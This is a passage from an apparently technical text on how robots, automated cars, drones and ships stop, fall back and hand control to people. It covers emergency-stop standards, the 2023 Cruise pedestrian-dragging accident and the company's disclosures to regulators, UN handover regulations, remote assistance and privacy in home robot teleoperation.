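The warehouse carrier described earlier needs 2 m to brake from 2 m/s. A category 1 stop cuts its power once it has stopped. A category 2 stop takes the same distance but keeps the power on, so the motors can hold the carrier on a ramp.

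A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately, but the carrier keeps moving until brakes or friction stop it. If a carrier travelling at 2 m/s has spring-loaded brakes that slow it at 3 m/s², it stops within 0.7 m and may throw its load forward. If it has no brakes and friction slows it at only 0.2 m/s², it rolls for 10 m.

Stop categories 1 and 2 depend on a controller that may be faulty. Designers often add a timer to category 1, which cuts the power after a set delay even if the machine is still moving. Category 2 leaves the motors powered, so it needs continued monitoring because a fault could start them again. ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops, permits only categories 0 and 1, so an emergency stop must end with the motors unpowered.

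ISO 13850 also provides that an emergency stop "shall not be applied as a substitute for safeguarding measures". A person has to notice the danger, decide to act and reach the button before it can work. If that takes two seconds, the carrier has travelled 4 m. Until then, guards, scanners and speed limits have to protect people.

ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, requires both an emergency stop and a protective stop. Its 2025 revision added the rules for people and robots sharing a workspace, which ISO had previously published separately. The standard deals mainly with arms on a fixed base, which do not topple when they lose power.

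### Machines that cannot simply stop

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* argues that no single response is safe in every situation. An immediate stop can be hazardous when a robot is balancing, supporting a load or touching someone, and the right response may be a transition designed for the task.

Even a fixed arm can cause harm by stopping. Most industrial arms have joint brakes that engage when the power fails, but an unsupported joint can drop by up to about 5 cm if the brakes take a tenth of a second to engage. The gripper is a greater concern because, if it needs electricity or suction to hold on, a category 0 stop releases the load. A casting that falls 1.5 m lands at 5.4 m/s. A spring-closed gripper holds the load without power, but it also keeps a trapped hand clamped.

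A two-legged robot needs power to stay upright, so an emergency stop that cuts power immediately can make it fall. If it tipped over like a rigid column 1.7 m tall, its top would hit the floor at about 7 m/s, up to 1.7 m from its feet. A real robot's knees would probably buckle, changing these figures, but it could still hit the person who has just pressed a stop button on its body. In a category 1 stop, the robot could kneel before losing power, unless the fault is in the balance controller.

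ISO is drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright, whether on legs or wheels. Its published scope covers safe design, protective measures and information for users in general terms, but does not specify how long a robot may keep its motors powered after someone presses the emergency stop button.

Cutting the power is even worse for a multirotor drone. From a height of 50 m, it would fall for 3.2 seconds and, without air resistance, hit the ground at 31 m/s. The drone's equivalent of a category 2 stop is hovering, which drains the battery and so cannot be the final state. Landing on the spot is safe only if nobody is below.

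### Withdrawing authority without stopping

A robot lifting a patient from a bed into a wheelchair presents a different problem. If it halts halfway, its brakes may hold, but the patient is left hanging. Tord Johan Eide and Einar Holt of the company Wybe Labs use this case in *ARC-2* to support their distinction between withdrawing authority and stopping. They propose six steps:

1. The robot loses its full authorisation and switches to a fallback mode with tighter limits.
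2. It reduces its speed and autonomy to the minimum it needs to reach a safe intermediate point.
3. It completes the current action as far as that point, for example by returning the patient to a supported position.
4. It asks a qualified person to take over and reports its condition and the reason.
5. If nobody takes over within a set time, it makes a category 1 or 2 stop.
6. If it breaches a hard safety limit, it may have to make a category 0 stop immediately, whatever it is doing.

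In step 3 the robot is still moving but has little authority, whereas the hospital robot waiting for a visitor to pass has stopped but keeps its full authority. A designer who uses a single "stop" command both to halt motion and to remove authority can't describe either robot correctly.

The last step, however, brings back the original danger. Eide and Holt list excessive force among the hard limits. If a frightened patient grabs the robot's arm and pushes the force over the limit, the robot might cut its power with the patient in the air. A designer would have to decide whether cutting power immediately is the safer response for each hard limit at each stage of the lift.

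This is a company's proposal, not a standard, and Wybe Labs has not tested it on real or simulated robots. None of the first five steps begins if the mechanism that withdraws authority fails, but Eide and Holt do not say whether that mechanism is itself a safety function that needs a certified level of reliability. They also do not say how long each step may take.

### Stopping in a live lane

A car that stops in a live lane risks being hit from behind. The European Commission therefore requires a minimal risk manoeuvre to end in the safest possible place, given the traffic and road layout. The car should normally aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s². At that rate, a car travelling at 30 m/s needs 7.5 seconds and about 112 m to stop, and it may also have to steer across other lanes. Reaching a fallback state can thus require working sensors and steering, and a correct map.

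Cities also object to robotaxis that stop in the road. San Francisco had criticised robotaxi companies for blocking streets and emergency crews well before the power cut of December 2025. Koopman suggests this criticism may have encouraged the robotaxi company Cruise to make its cars clear the lane quickly, even after a collision.

### The Cruise accident of 2 October 2023

In January 2024 Cruise (2024) filed two commissioned reports with the California Public Utilities Commission. One, by the engineering firm Exponent, analysed the technical causes. The other, by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, examined what Cruise told regulators. Neither report is fully independent. Cruise supplied Exponent's data, and the published version of Exponent's analysis has long redactions. Quinn Emanuel's clients included Cruise and its majority owner, General Motors. Bryant Walker Smith observed in a commentary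 for Stanford CIS that the legal report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but does not mention those at General Motors.

At 9:29 p.m. an empty Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side from a green light at Market Street. A pedestrian was crossing on the far side against the signal. She passed through the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's lane. The times below come from Exponent's reconstruction and are measured from the moment the Cruise car hit her.

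| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph (35 km/h) without braking |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car's software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h); a front wheel then runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her beneath it |
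| 5.8 | A mismatch in wheel rotation triggers another stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to its final stop, about 20 feet (6 m) further on |

The Nissan's driver fled. Exponent calculated that the Cruise car could have avoided the pedestrian if it had commanded braking 0.78 seconds before impact. She landed in its lane at that moment, which left no time to recognise her. Exponent concluded that the collision may have been unavoidable and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too.

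Koopman objects that the danger was visible earlier. While the pedestrian was still crossing the Cruise car's lane, the car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because it predicted she would be out of the way in time. It then tracked her as she stood in traffic, and its camera recorded the Nissan hitting her, but the software did not slow the car in response to either event.

The second movement is less open to dispute. The software correctly detected a collision, then estimated its severity, partly from which side of the car had been struck. It inferred the side from its latest tracking data. The pedestrian was lying too low for the relevant laser sensors to detect more than a raised leg, and the software placed her beside the car when she was in front of it. A frontal impact would have led to what Exponent calls an "emergency stop", which is a protective stop in the terms used here because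 no person commanded it. The software treated a side impact as less severe and responded with a pullover into the outermost lane.

The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not accept its position as a place to stop. With a correct map, the car would probably have stayed where it was despite the misjudged impact.

During the pullover the car reached 7.7 mph (12 km/h). One of its cameras showed the pedestrian's lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. The car stopped dragging her because her body resisted its motion and made one wheel turn differently from the others, which the software registered as a loss of driving capability. Otherwise the car might have continued for up to 100 feet (30 m). Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was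 already pulling over. Exponent judged that an attentive human driver would have known that something had happened and would not have driven on without investigating.

### What Cruise told regulators

At 3:45 the next morning, a Cruise engineer posted in a company chat channel that the car had moved with the pedestrian beneath it. More than 100 employees knew this before Cruise briefed officials that day, according to Quinn Emanuel. In a preparatory meeting, Cruise's deputy general counsel called the movement the "biggest issue". Cruise still planned to play a 45-second video and wait for questions.

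| Audience | What they saw | Did Cruise mention the dragging? |
|---|---|---|
| Mayor's office | The full video, over a poor connection | No |
| NHTSA, the federal road safety agency | An interrupted video; the full file about three hours later | Not at the meeting, nor in the 1-day and 10-day reports; the 30-day report did |
| California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Disputed | No |
| City transport, police and fire departments | The full video | Yes |
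| Journalists | A clip that ended at about the moment of impact | No; Cruise said the car stopped immediately |

The DMV says the video it was shown ended at the first stop and that it learned of the dragging from another agency. Most of the Cruise staff who attended the meeting recall playing the full video, and a forensic check of the presenter's computer was inconclusive. Two of them also recall the presenter saying the car had entered a "minimal risk condition". Quinn Emanuel rightly gives this little weight. California defines the term as a "low-risk operating condition", which would not lead a listener to picture a car moving with a person trapped underneath.

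Cruise kept giving journalists the statement about an immediate stop after senior managers had learned it was false. One communications executive argued that the company had no obligation to share anything with the press.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that Cruise had set out to mislead them. The firm based this conclusion on company documents and interviews with Cruise staff and contractors, and interviewed no regulators. Its report also includes second-hand accounts that an employee said "we dodged a bullet" after the DMV meeting.

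The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, and Cruise later recalled 950 vehicles. Its chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine other executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) cites a news report that Cruise also paid the pedestrian more than $8 million.

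### The missing post-collision mode

After a collision, Cruise's software tried to choose the right manoeuvre. The car had no mode that prevented it from moving after any collision, regardless of how the software had classified the impact. Koopman recommends that a vehicle stay still after a collision until the position of every vulnerable road user is unambiguous, including anyone who may be under the vehicle.

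In the notation used for the hospital robot, this adds a mode C with δ(m, contact) = C for every mode m in which the car drives itself. In C the brakes stay on and the software may not start any manoeuvre, including a pullover. A remote operator holds command until emergency crews arrive, and must first call those crews and locate everyone involved. The car leaves C only on @T(operator signs a release) WHEN (everyone is located).

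On 2 October, this rule would have required only that the software detect a collision, which it did. The car would have stopped after 1.78 seconds and stayed there, even though the software mistook the collision for a side impact and the map was faulty.

Before releasing a robot from an emergency stop, the operator must have to answer a specific question, such as where the injured person is. Cruise's remote staff classed the accident as a "minor collision", although one of them later recalled seeing the pedestrian thrown onto the bonnet. An operator who only had to choose a severity level could therefore release the car when it should stay stopped. To state where the pedestrian is, the operator would have to look for her, and if the cameras couldn't show the space under the car, someone would have to go and check.

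The European Commission's 2022 rules also did not clearly forbid a car from moving after an accident while a person might be under it. They required the software to aim to stop the car and perform a minimal risk manoeuvre. The car could resume normal operation only once self-checks or an operator had confirmed that it was in a safe state. But pulling over could itself be the minimal risk manoeuvre, and it came before that confirmation. The definition of the condition in which the manoeuvre should end mentioned only the risk of a crash, not the risk to a person already under the wheels. The Commission has since amended the rules.

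In a post-collision mode, a car that had clipped a traffic cone would block its lane until remote help responded, which could have taken a long time after the power cut in San Francisco. Koopman accepts this drawback and considers a brief wait for remote help justified, despite any public pressure to keep traffic moving.

### Ranking the fallback states

Most robots have several possible fallback states, and the designer has to decide which the robot should try first. The designer first rules out those the robot cannot reach with the equipment that still works. For example, a drone without satellite positioning may be unable to fly home but still able to land. The designer then removes any that would break a firm prohibition, such as a ban on moving after a collision. The remaining states can be ranked by expected harm, taking into account the time until help arrives.

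Whether a car should stay in its lane or pull over depends on what has just happened. Let p be the chance that another vehicle hits the car if it waits in its lane, and q the chance that a person is under the car. Suppose that moving would certainly injure a person underneath, that this injury would be as severe as the collision, and that pulling over is otherwise harmless. Staying put is then better whenever q is greater than p. Say p is 1 in 1,000 in two cases with the same road and traffic. After an ordinary sensor fault, q might be 1 in a million, so the car should pull over. After the car has hit something that may be a person, q might be 1 in 10, so it should stay where it is.

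*A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving* (Fu, Groote et al., 2020) sets out a detailed, fixed ranking of fallback states. If a backup system fails, the car drives to a repair shop. If the main system fails, or the car leaves its design domain, the backup pulls the car over gently. Further faults lead to a quick pullover or a stop in the lane, and the last resort is to brake as hard as possible without using any sensors. This state comes last because it needs almost no working equipment, so the car can nearly always reach it.

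They modelled the design as a set of state machines and had software check every reachable combination of states, more than a billion in the final version. In an earlier version, the check found a deadlock that appeared when the network could hold three messages but not when it could hold one or two. Road testing could easily have missed this error.

In their proof, however, Fu and colleagues assumed that the car detects every fault, that mode changes are instantaneous and never fail, and that only certain combinations of faults occur. They also treated the car as safe as soon as it begins either of the last two stops. The Cruise accident did not fit several of these assumptions. Exponent found no hardware or software fault that could have contributed to it, so a ranking triggered by faults would not have applied. The danger also began after the car had stopped.

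The main objection to any ranking fixed in advance is that it covers only the cases its designers thought of. Koopman reports that Cruise employees called the idea of tracking the pedestrian through such an accident an "insane hypothetical". The alternative, letting the robot assess each situation and choose for itself, can also fail. The Cruise car chose between stopping and pulling over based on its own estimate of the impact, and the estimate was wrong.

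A flexible choice depends on how accurately the robot perceives its surroundings, and its perception is least reliable just after a collision. It is better to let the robot choose while its sensors agree and nothing has touched it, and to apply a fixed prohibition on moving after contact. This prohibition will sometimes be wrong, for example if the car has stopped on a railway crossing, so a person who can see the scene needs the authority to override it.

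## Human takeover and remote help

In a human takeover, direct control passes from the robot to a person, who may be on board, nearby or in a distant office. The robot keeps direct control during remote assistance, and the person only gives advice or permission. For example, an operator who has to get a car off a railway crossing can take over and drive it, or can assist remotely by telling its software to move.

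### Five ways to step in

Whoever sends commands straight to the motors, brakes and steering has direct control. The table shows who has it in five common cases and who should be able to refuse.

| Case | Who holds direct control | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| The robot requests a takeover | The robot until somebody accepts, then that person | The person, by declining or not responding; the robot then enters a fallback state |
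| A person decides to take over | The robot until the transfer, then the person | The robot, if the person is not ready; some rules do not allow this |
| Remote driving | The remote driver | The driver, before accepting; the robot, if the connection is too slow or the driver unauthorised |
| Remote assistance | The robot | The robot, if its own safety checks contradict the advice; the assistant, by withholding permission |
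| An outsider such as a firefighter steps in | The firefighter, if allowed to drive; otherwise the robot or a remote driver | The operating company may refuse to let an outsider drive, but the robot should always obey an order to stop |

Britain proposed similar distinctions for road vehicles in October 2026, in a paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. The paper sorts remote support into four categories. Remote termination disables automated driving until somebody withdraws the order. In remote fleet management, staff observe the vehicles without driving them. Remote assistance supplies information while the system drives. In remote driving, a distant person steers, brakes and accelerates.

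Remote assistance can look a lot like remote driving, for example when a worker draws a path around a parked lorry for the car to follow. But if the connection fails, a car under remote assistance can still brake for a child on the suggested path, while a remotely driven car has no driver and must enter a fallback state.

IMO has no separate term for remote assistance. In the MASS Code, remote operation means operating a ship's functions or systems from outside the ship, and a "control action" can be acquiring or analyzing information, making a decision, or carrying it out. A person ashore who identifies a faint radar echo as a fishing boat therefore takes part in control, even though software is steering. An owner who uses only the Code's terms could record this work and hands-on steering under the same heading.

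### The handover, step by step

Suppose a car is travelling at 100 km/h while its driver reads. It learns that roadworks 600 m ahead lie outside its operating envelope. A sound handover has seven steps:

1. **Request.** The car signals that it needs a driver, using light together with sound or vibration.
2. **Information.** It shows the reason, the distance to the roadworks and the time left.
3. **Readiness check.** It checks that the driver is in the seat, can reach the controls and is looking at the road.
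4. **Acceptance.** The driver does something deliberate that could not happen by accident, such as gripping the wheel and pressing a button.
5. **Transfer.** The driver's commands take effect and the software stops steering.
6. **Confirmation.** The car shows that the driver is now in control and logs the time.
7. **Outcome without acceptance.** If nobody has accepted by the deadline, the car enters a fallback state.

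The deadline depends on the car's stopping distance. If the warning comes at distance D from the problem, and the car travels at speed v and brakes at rate a, the driver has (D − v²/2a) / v seconds to accept control. At 100 km/h the car covers 27.8 m a second, and braking at 4 m/s² it needs 96 m to stop. With 600 m of warning, the driver has 18 seconds. With 300 m, the driver has 7.3 seconds, or about ten if the car immediately slows to about 80 km/h.

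The robot must keep control until the human accepts it, because the human may not be ready to take over when asked. If a car's software stopped steering as soon as it made the request, a driver who needed 2.7 seconds to respond would travel 75 m with nobody steering. If the software releases control too late, it and the driver may both steer at once. The car may then hit an obstacle because the driver steers left around it while the software steers right.

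Remote takeover is also difficult because messages can get lost. If the driver's acceptance never arrives, the robot rightly keeps control. If the acceptance arrives but the robot's confirmation is lost, the robot may have released control to a driver who does not know they have it. Requiring the driver to reply to the confirmation does not solve the problem, since that reply can also get lost. Engineers can limit the danger by making the robot give up control only while it receives a steady stream of commands, and enter a fallback state when the stream stops.

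### Ten seconds on the motorway

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets out how cars with automated lane keeping hand control to a human driver. It comes from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts the main international forum for vehicle rules. The regulation covers systems that steer and control speed at up to 130 km/h. They may operate only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic.

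Under Regulation 157, a system that needs the driver to take over issues a "transition demand". The cause may be a planned event, such as the motorway exit, or an unplanned one, such as bad weather, missing lane markings or a load falling from a lorry. If the driver does not respond, the car performs a minimum risk manoeuvre, which normally begins no earlier than 10 seconds after the demand. In 10 seconds, the car travels 278 m at 100 km/h and 361 m at 130 km/h.

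The system keeps driving during those 10 seconds. It may slow down, and it must escalate its warning within four seconds. It must also switch off whatever the driver was watching on the car's own screens, but it cannot do the same on a phone. If a severe failure makes 10 more seconds of automated driving unsafe, the manoeuvre can begin at once.

Some hazards leave no time for a handover. UNECE defines a collision risk as imminent when the car cannot avoid the collision by braking at less than 5 m/s². At 100 km/h, this includes any stationary obstacle closer than about 77 m. The system must then brake or swerve by itself, even if it has already asked the driver to take over.

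Regulation 157 also requires the system to monitor whether the driver is available. The system must have detected at least two separate signs of this, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, within the last 30 seconds. These signs show that a driver is awake, but not that the driver is paying attention to the road.

The driver may override the system at any time, so the system must not block a takeover. In Regulation 157, a "system override" is a driver's input that takes priority while the system is still active. IMO uses "override" to mean taking full control of a function. A remote centre that handles both ships and road vehicles would need to specify which meaning its procedures use.

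### Regulation 185 and the right to refuse

UN Regulation 185 covers automated driving systems in general, including those in cars with no driver's controls. A UN forum approved it in June 2026, and in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, UN News expected the rules to enter into force in about a month. That was too early for Regulation 185, which the United Nations (2026) still called a draft in a treaty notice dated 30 July. The notice gave countries six months to object. The regulation will be adopted unless more than one-fifth of the countries in the agreement object, so it can take effect at the end of January 2027.

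According to *The UN GTR for ADS* by AUTOCRYPT, a vehicle security company, the regulation distinguishes ADSF-1 automated driving features, which need a "fallback user" to resume control on request, from ADSF-2 features, which do not. AUTOCRYPT adds that an ADSF-1 system must check that the user is ready before it transfers control. If there is no user, or the user does not respond, the vehicle must enter a mitigated risk condition.

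A car with an ADSF-2 feature may still have a person in the driving seat. According to *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a proposal from the engineering standards body SAE International, the feature's fallback response must not depend on that person. A passenger with a driving licence has no duty to watch the road. SAE also says that both types of feature must aim to stop in a safe and lawful place after leaving their operational design domain.

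Several governments think the handover rules need more detail. In September and October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European road safety group proposed a set of amendments, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises. They would change most steps of the handover:

| Step | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Request | An early notice to get ready does not start the handover. Once it starts, the car must use a visual signal plus sound or vibration, and strengthen the warning if the user does not re-engage in time |
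| Information | The car suspends any non-driving activity, such as a film, that it allowed only because automation was active |
| Readiness | The user must be physically able to operate the controls, look at the relevant areas and have responded appropriately |
| Transfer | The system gradually reduces its control as the user takes over, and can increase it again if the car responds unsafely |
| No acceptance | The car enters a mitigated risk condition, or returns to automated driving if the user had started the handover; it tells the user why |

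The readiness rule would replace a requirement to touch the steering wheel. This is a clear improvement, because a driver can rest a hand on the wheel while looking at a phone. Draft guidance from spring 2026, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, lists the areas a driver might need to look at, including the windscreen, side windows, mirrors and instruments. It does not specify how many of them the driver must check, because that depends on the feature and the situation. UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) could be adopted in March 2027.

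Under the amendments, the system would also have to respond to a user's request to take over, but for ADSF-2 features it could begin the handover only if it determined that the user was available to drive. The sponsors argue that the present wording could seem to require the system to begin a handover whenever somebody asks. With the change, a drunk passenger who grabbed the wheel of a driverless car would not necessarily get control of it.

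A system that checks a person's readiness before handing over control may refuse when the person is right. A passenger may see a lorry shedding its load before the sensors detect it. A fixed right to override, as in Regulation 157, protects against faulty software, while a readiness check protects against unfit drivers. Designers can get much of both protections by treating braking and steering requests differently. The car can respond to the brake pedal almost immediately, after checking for traffic close behind, but require proof of readiness before it hands over the steering.

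During a gradual transfer, both the person and the software influence the car for a second or two, which makes it harder to tell who is in command. The amendments deal with this by requiring the system to maintain safe control until the procedure is complete. The log would still need to record both sets of commands during that time.

### Prepared at all times at sea

IMO expects more of people. Under section 8.7 of the MASS Code, the crew and remote operators who manage a ship should be prepared at all times to step in for an autonomous function, and the change should not jeopardise the task. The reason is that a ship can do only so much without people. They should also have ample time and enough information to understand the situation, assume responsibility and exercise control.

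These two provisions are compatible only if the ship detects trouble early. An operator who has been watching three quiet ships cannot be fully prepared to steer a fourth through a crowded strait. But a ship at 14 knots covers only 72 m in 10 seconds, and in open water there may be many minutes to brief an operator. In a harbour there is much less time, and a ship needs far more room to stop than a car. A single takeover deadline for the whole voyage would be either needlessly strict in open water or too loose in port. Under the Code, the owner and the approving government set the figure, and the software should let people take over in a time that minimises risk and disruption.

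The Code also calls for remote operators to actively take part in testing the system in real situations before certification. This matters because operators may not understand warnings that are clear to the engineers who built the handover.

A control centre's authority to control a ship has to be revocable, because an attacker who has stolen a password can pass an ordinary identity check. If attackers compromise a centre, a separate mechanism should isolate it and shut down its communications and control. The ship should then either enter a fallback state until it can connect to a secure centre, or let another location take control, possibly its own bridge. It should reconnect to the compromised centre only after somebody has confirmed that the centre is secure.

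### How fast and how well people take over

Average takeover times are well below 10 seconds. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter, Varotto and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, most of them in simulators. The mean of the studies' 520 average takeover times was about 2.7 seconds. People responded faster when the situation was urgent, when they had already practised a takeover in the same experiment, and when the warning used sound or vibration. They responded more slowly when they held a device such as a phone or looked away from the road.

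A deadline has to allow enough time for slow drivers as well as average ones. Zhang and colleagues also found that times varied more between people in conditions where the average was longer, so a distraction that delays the typical driver tends to delay the slowest driver by more. Drivers may also perform worse on the road than in the experiments, where participants knew they were being tested and had usually been driving for less than an hour.

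*Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) reports that takeover times vary widely when nothing is urgent. Its 26 participants sat in a simulated car at 70 mph (113 km/h) and resumed control at their own pace, sometimes while reading. The median time was about 4.6 seconds without reading and 6.1 seconds with it, but individual times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds. Some drivers would have missed a 10-second deadline, but they might well have hurried if the car had sounded an alarm, so these results do not predict how many would fail in an emergency.

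A fast response can also be a poor one. In *"Take over!"*, Gold, Damböck, Lorenz and Bengler (2013) gave drivers in a simulator either five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle. Those with five seconds decided sooner, but they braked more and checked their mirrors less. Rating drivers only by how soon they put a hand on the wheel would therefore favor the five-second group.

Steering takes longer still to recover. In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson, Lai and colleagues (2014) switched off a simulated car's automation either at regular intervals or when drivers had been looking away from the road. Drivers held the car steadier when they could predict the change, but in both conditions they needed 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their position in the lane. At 100 km/h, a car travels about a kilometre in that time. This result could justify keeping lane-keeping and emergency braking active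 as assistance for the first minute of manual driving.

People are also poor at waiting for something to go wrong. The European Transport Safety Council's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* argues that drivers naturally become less attentive as systems grow more capable. The council is a campaign group giving its opinion, and it was objecting to driver assistance, which a person must supervise constantly. But its argument applies with more force to IMO's always-prepared operator, who may watch a screen for weeks without having to intervene. Regulation 157 is more realistic because it lets the driver stop watching and then gives a warning.

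### Driving and advising from a distance

A remote driver has to understand an unfamiliar scene through delayed camera images, without feeling the vehicle move. Neumeier, Wintersberger, Frison and colleagues (2019), in *Teleoperation*, had 28 people drive a simulated vehicle with different delays between giving a command and seeing its effect. A delay of about 300 milliseconds was enough to make their driving worse, and delay also reduced their confidence in remote driving. In 300 milliseconds, a vehicle moves about 4 m at 50 km/h but less than half a metre at walking pace, which is one reason to limit remote driving to low speeds.

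Finding a free operator adds further delay. If an operator takes 20 seconds to connect and another 20 to understand the scene, a car at 50 km/h travels more than 500 m in that time. Remote driving is therefore too slow to prevent an imminent crash and works best when the vehicle has already stopped.

Remote assistance tolerates delay better because the robot avoids collisions by itself. Waymo describes such a service in *Fleet response* (2024). A car that meets an ambiguous situation can send a question to a human agent, who sees live camera views and a three-dimensional picture of what the car has detected. The agent might confirm which lanes are closed, tell the car to use a particular lane or propose a path. Waymo says the car remains in control at all times and does not rely solely on the agent's answer.

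This is the company's own account, but the design has a clear safety advantage over remote driving, because the car's checks can stop a wrong answer from doing harm. Those checks are weakest in the situations where the car needs help, such as when it cannot tell whether a lane is open. An agent who wrongly says the lane is open may therefore send the car into roadworks, although it would still brake for a worker it detected.

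Even so, the car may need a prompt answer, as it did in the San Francisco power cut. The British paper on remote support suggests possible new requirements for what a system does when expected support does not arrive. The adopted text of Regulation 185 does not cover remote assistance, which GlobalAutoRegs reports is an item for the next phase of work. In the United States, NHTSA opened a consultation in July 2026, due to close in July 2027, on new voluntary guidance whose proposed chapters include remote assistance and emergency responders.

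### When a firefighter steps in

Police officers and firefighters have legal powers over traffic, but they have no account with the operating company and may never have seen the vehicle before. British draft guidance on Regulation 185, from April 2026, calls them "road safety agents" and says they might, for example, order a vehicle to pull over, give way, stop after a collision, move out of the way or avoid a road. They may give the order with a siren, a flashing light, a loudspeaker or a written sign.

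The automated system needs a way to detect and respond to such orders. If the car has a fallback user, the system can hand over control to that person. Otherwise the manufacturer may rely on remote intervention or let the officer drive. Remote intervention is easier to control, but a firefighter in an emergency cannot wait on hold for a remote operator. Letting the officer drive needs no network, but the vehicle must have a wheel and pedals, and the officer must have been shown how to unlock them.

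A vehicle also has to distinguish a firefighter from a thief in a high-visibility jacket. It can obey an order to stop from almost anybody, because a needless stop usually does little harm, though a prankster could abuse this. An order to move should require a stronger check, such as confirmation by a remote operator who can see the uniform. After a collision, a firefighter who has looked under the vehicle may be the best person to release it from standstill.

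An outsider also needs to know whether the vehicle is driving itself. In October 2026, Japan proposed requirements for lamps at the front and rear that stay lit during automated driving. In surveys in Japan, Britain, the United States and Germany, about 70% of respondents supported showing on the outside of the vehicle whether it is driving itself. A police officer could use the lamps to decide whether to address the person in the front seat or the company, but lamps that signal only automated driving cannot show that a remote driver has taken over.

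### Robots that choose when to ask

A robot can request help when it leaves its envelope or detects a fault, and it can also learn when help is worth a person's time. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna, Novoseller and colleagues, 2021) presents an early method for this. The robot learns a task by imitating a person, who takes over at difficult moments, and each takeover provides more training data.

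The robot requests a takeover when either novelty or risk exceeds a threshold. It measures novelty by how much the next action varies across several copies of its control program, each trained on slightly different data. Risk is 1 − Q, where Q is the robot's estimate of its chance of completing the task from its current state, discounted for the time it will take. The supervisor chooses a budget for requests, such as 20% of the time, and the software sets both thresholds from the robot's earlier experience so that requests roughly match the budget.

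The robot regains control when its intended action is close to what the person is doing and its estimated risk has fallen below a threshold lower than the one that triggers a request for help. The gap between the two thresholds prevents control from switching back and forth repeatedly. For example, if the robot requests help at a risk of 0.4 and resumes at 0.2, a reading that fluctuates around 0.4 causes one takeover instead of several.

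In a user study, ten people each supervised three simulated robots while playing a card-matching memory game. Compared with the next best method, ThriftyDAgger improved the people's results by 58% and the robots' by 80%. The study was small, and its simulated robots could not harm anyone while waiting for help, but it shows that the timing of requests affects how well a person can do other work between requests.

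A budget for help requests becomes a problem if a designer treats it as a safety limit. On a bad day, a robot may need help for half of its working time, and thresholds tuned to a 20% budget could let it continue through dangerous situations without asking. A budget suits requests that save time or improve learning, but requests that prevent harm need a fixed threshold, however many there are, and a fallback state if nobody answers.

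Several robots may also need help at the same time. If each of three robots independently needs help 20% of the time, at least two need it together about 10% of the time. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) examines how to choose which robots get a person's attention first. In simulations with 100 robots, its best method achieved up to 8.8 times as much useful robot work per unit of human effort as the comparison methods.

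Later work tries to make robots more reliable at deciding when to ask for help. In *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023), Ren, Dixit, Bodrova and colleagues had a language model list possible next actions for a robot and score each one. They used a set of solved examples to choose a cut-off, so that the actions scoring above it would include a correct one in a chosen share of cases, say 85%. The robot acts if only one action scores above the cut-off and asks for help if several do. For example, a robot told to put "the bowl" in the microwave would ask which bowl if it saw a metal one and a plastic one.

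The 85% holds only if new situations resemble the solved examples, which is not guaranteed in an unfamiliar kitchen. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (Zhao, Simmons, Admoni and colleagues, 2025) relaxes this condition. The robot keeps updating its estimate of its own uncertainty using whatever feedback it gets. When the person began doing the task differently, the robot asked for help more often and learned the new way sooner. None of these methods checks whether the person asked for help is ready to take over.

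### A stranger's eyes in the home

A person who takes over a home robot remotely can also see inside the home. In October 2025, 1X opened orders for NEO, a humanoid robot, at $20,000 or $499 a month. NEO was meant to do some household chores by itself. For a chore it had not learned, the owner could schedule a session in which a 1X employee guided the robot remotely, and the company could use the recording to train NEO.

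Joanna Stern (2025) tried 1X's robot NEO for the *Wall Street Journal* article *I Tried the Robot That's Coming to Live With You*. A person wearing a virtual-reality headset controlled everything she saw it do. NEO took about five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher. The demonstration used an early robot and is weak evidence of how much NEO can do alone today, but it shows why 1X needed remote operators when it began taking orders.

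Bernt Børnich, the chief executive of 1X, told Stern that operators could not take control without the owner's approval. Owners could mark areas of the home as off limits, and the software could blur people in the operator's view. Lights on the robot would show when somebody was operating it. Børnich also acknowledged that the company needed data from homes to improve the product.

Scheduling the session solves several problems of an ordinary handover, because the operator is ready, the owner has agreed and nothing is urgent. It does not help if the robot gets stuck unexpectedly, such as at three in the morning while holding a pan. NEO then needs either a fallback state that requires no operator or the owner's advance permission for an emergency connection. Advance permission is convenient but weakens consent, because the owner may be asleep or undressed when the camera comes on.

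The owner's approval also does not cover visiting friends, cleaners or children, who may not know what the lights mean. Blurring hides faces, but the operator can still hear voices, see a letter on the table or notice that nobody is at home. A stricter design would have the robot announce each session aloud and let anyone in the room end it with a word or a button. The operator would lose control as soon as someone did this, so the robot would have to work alone to put down anything it was holding.

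## Who is responsible in each mode

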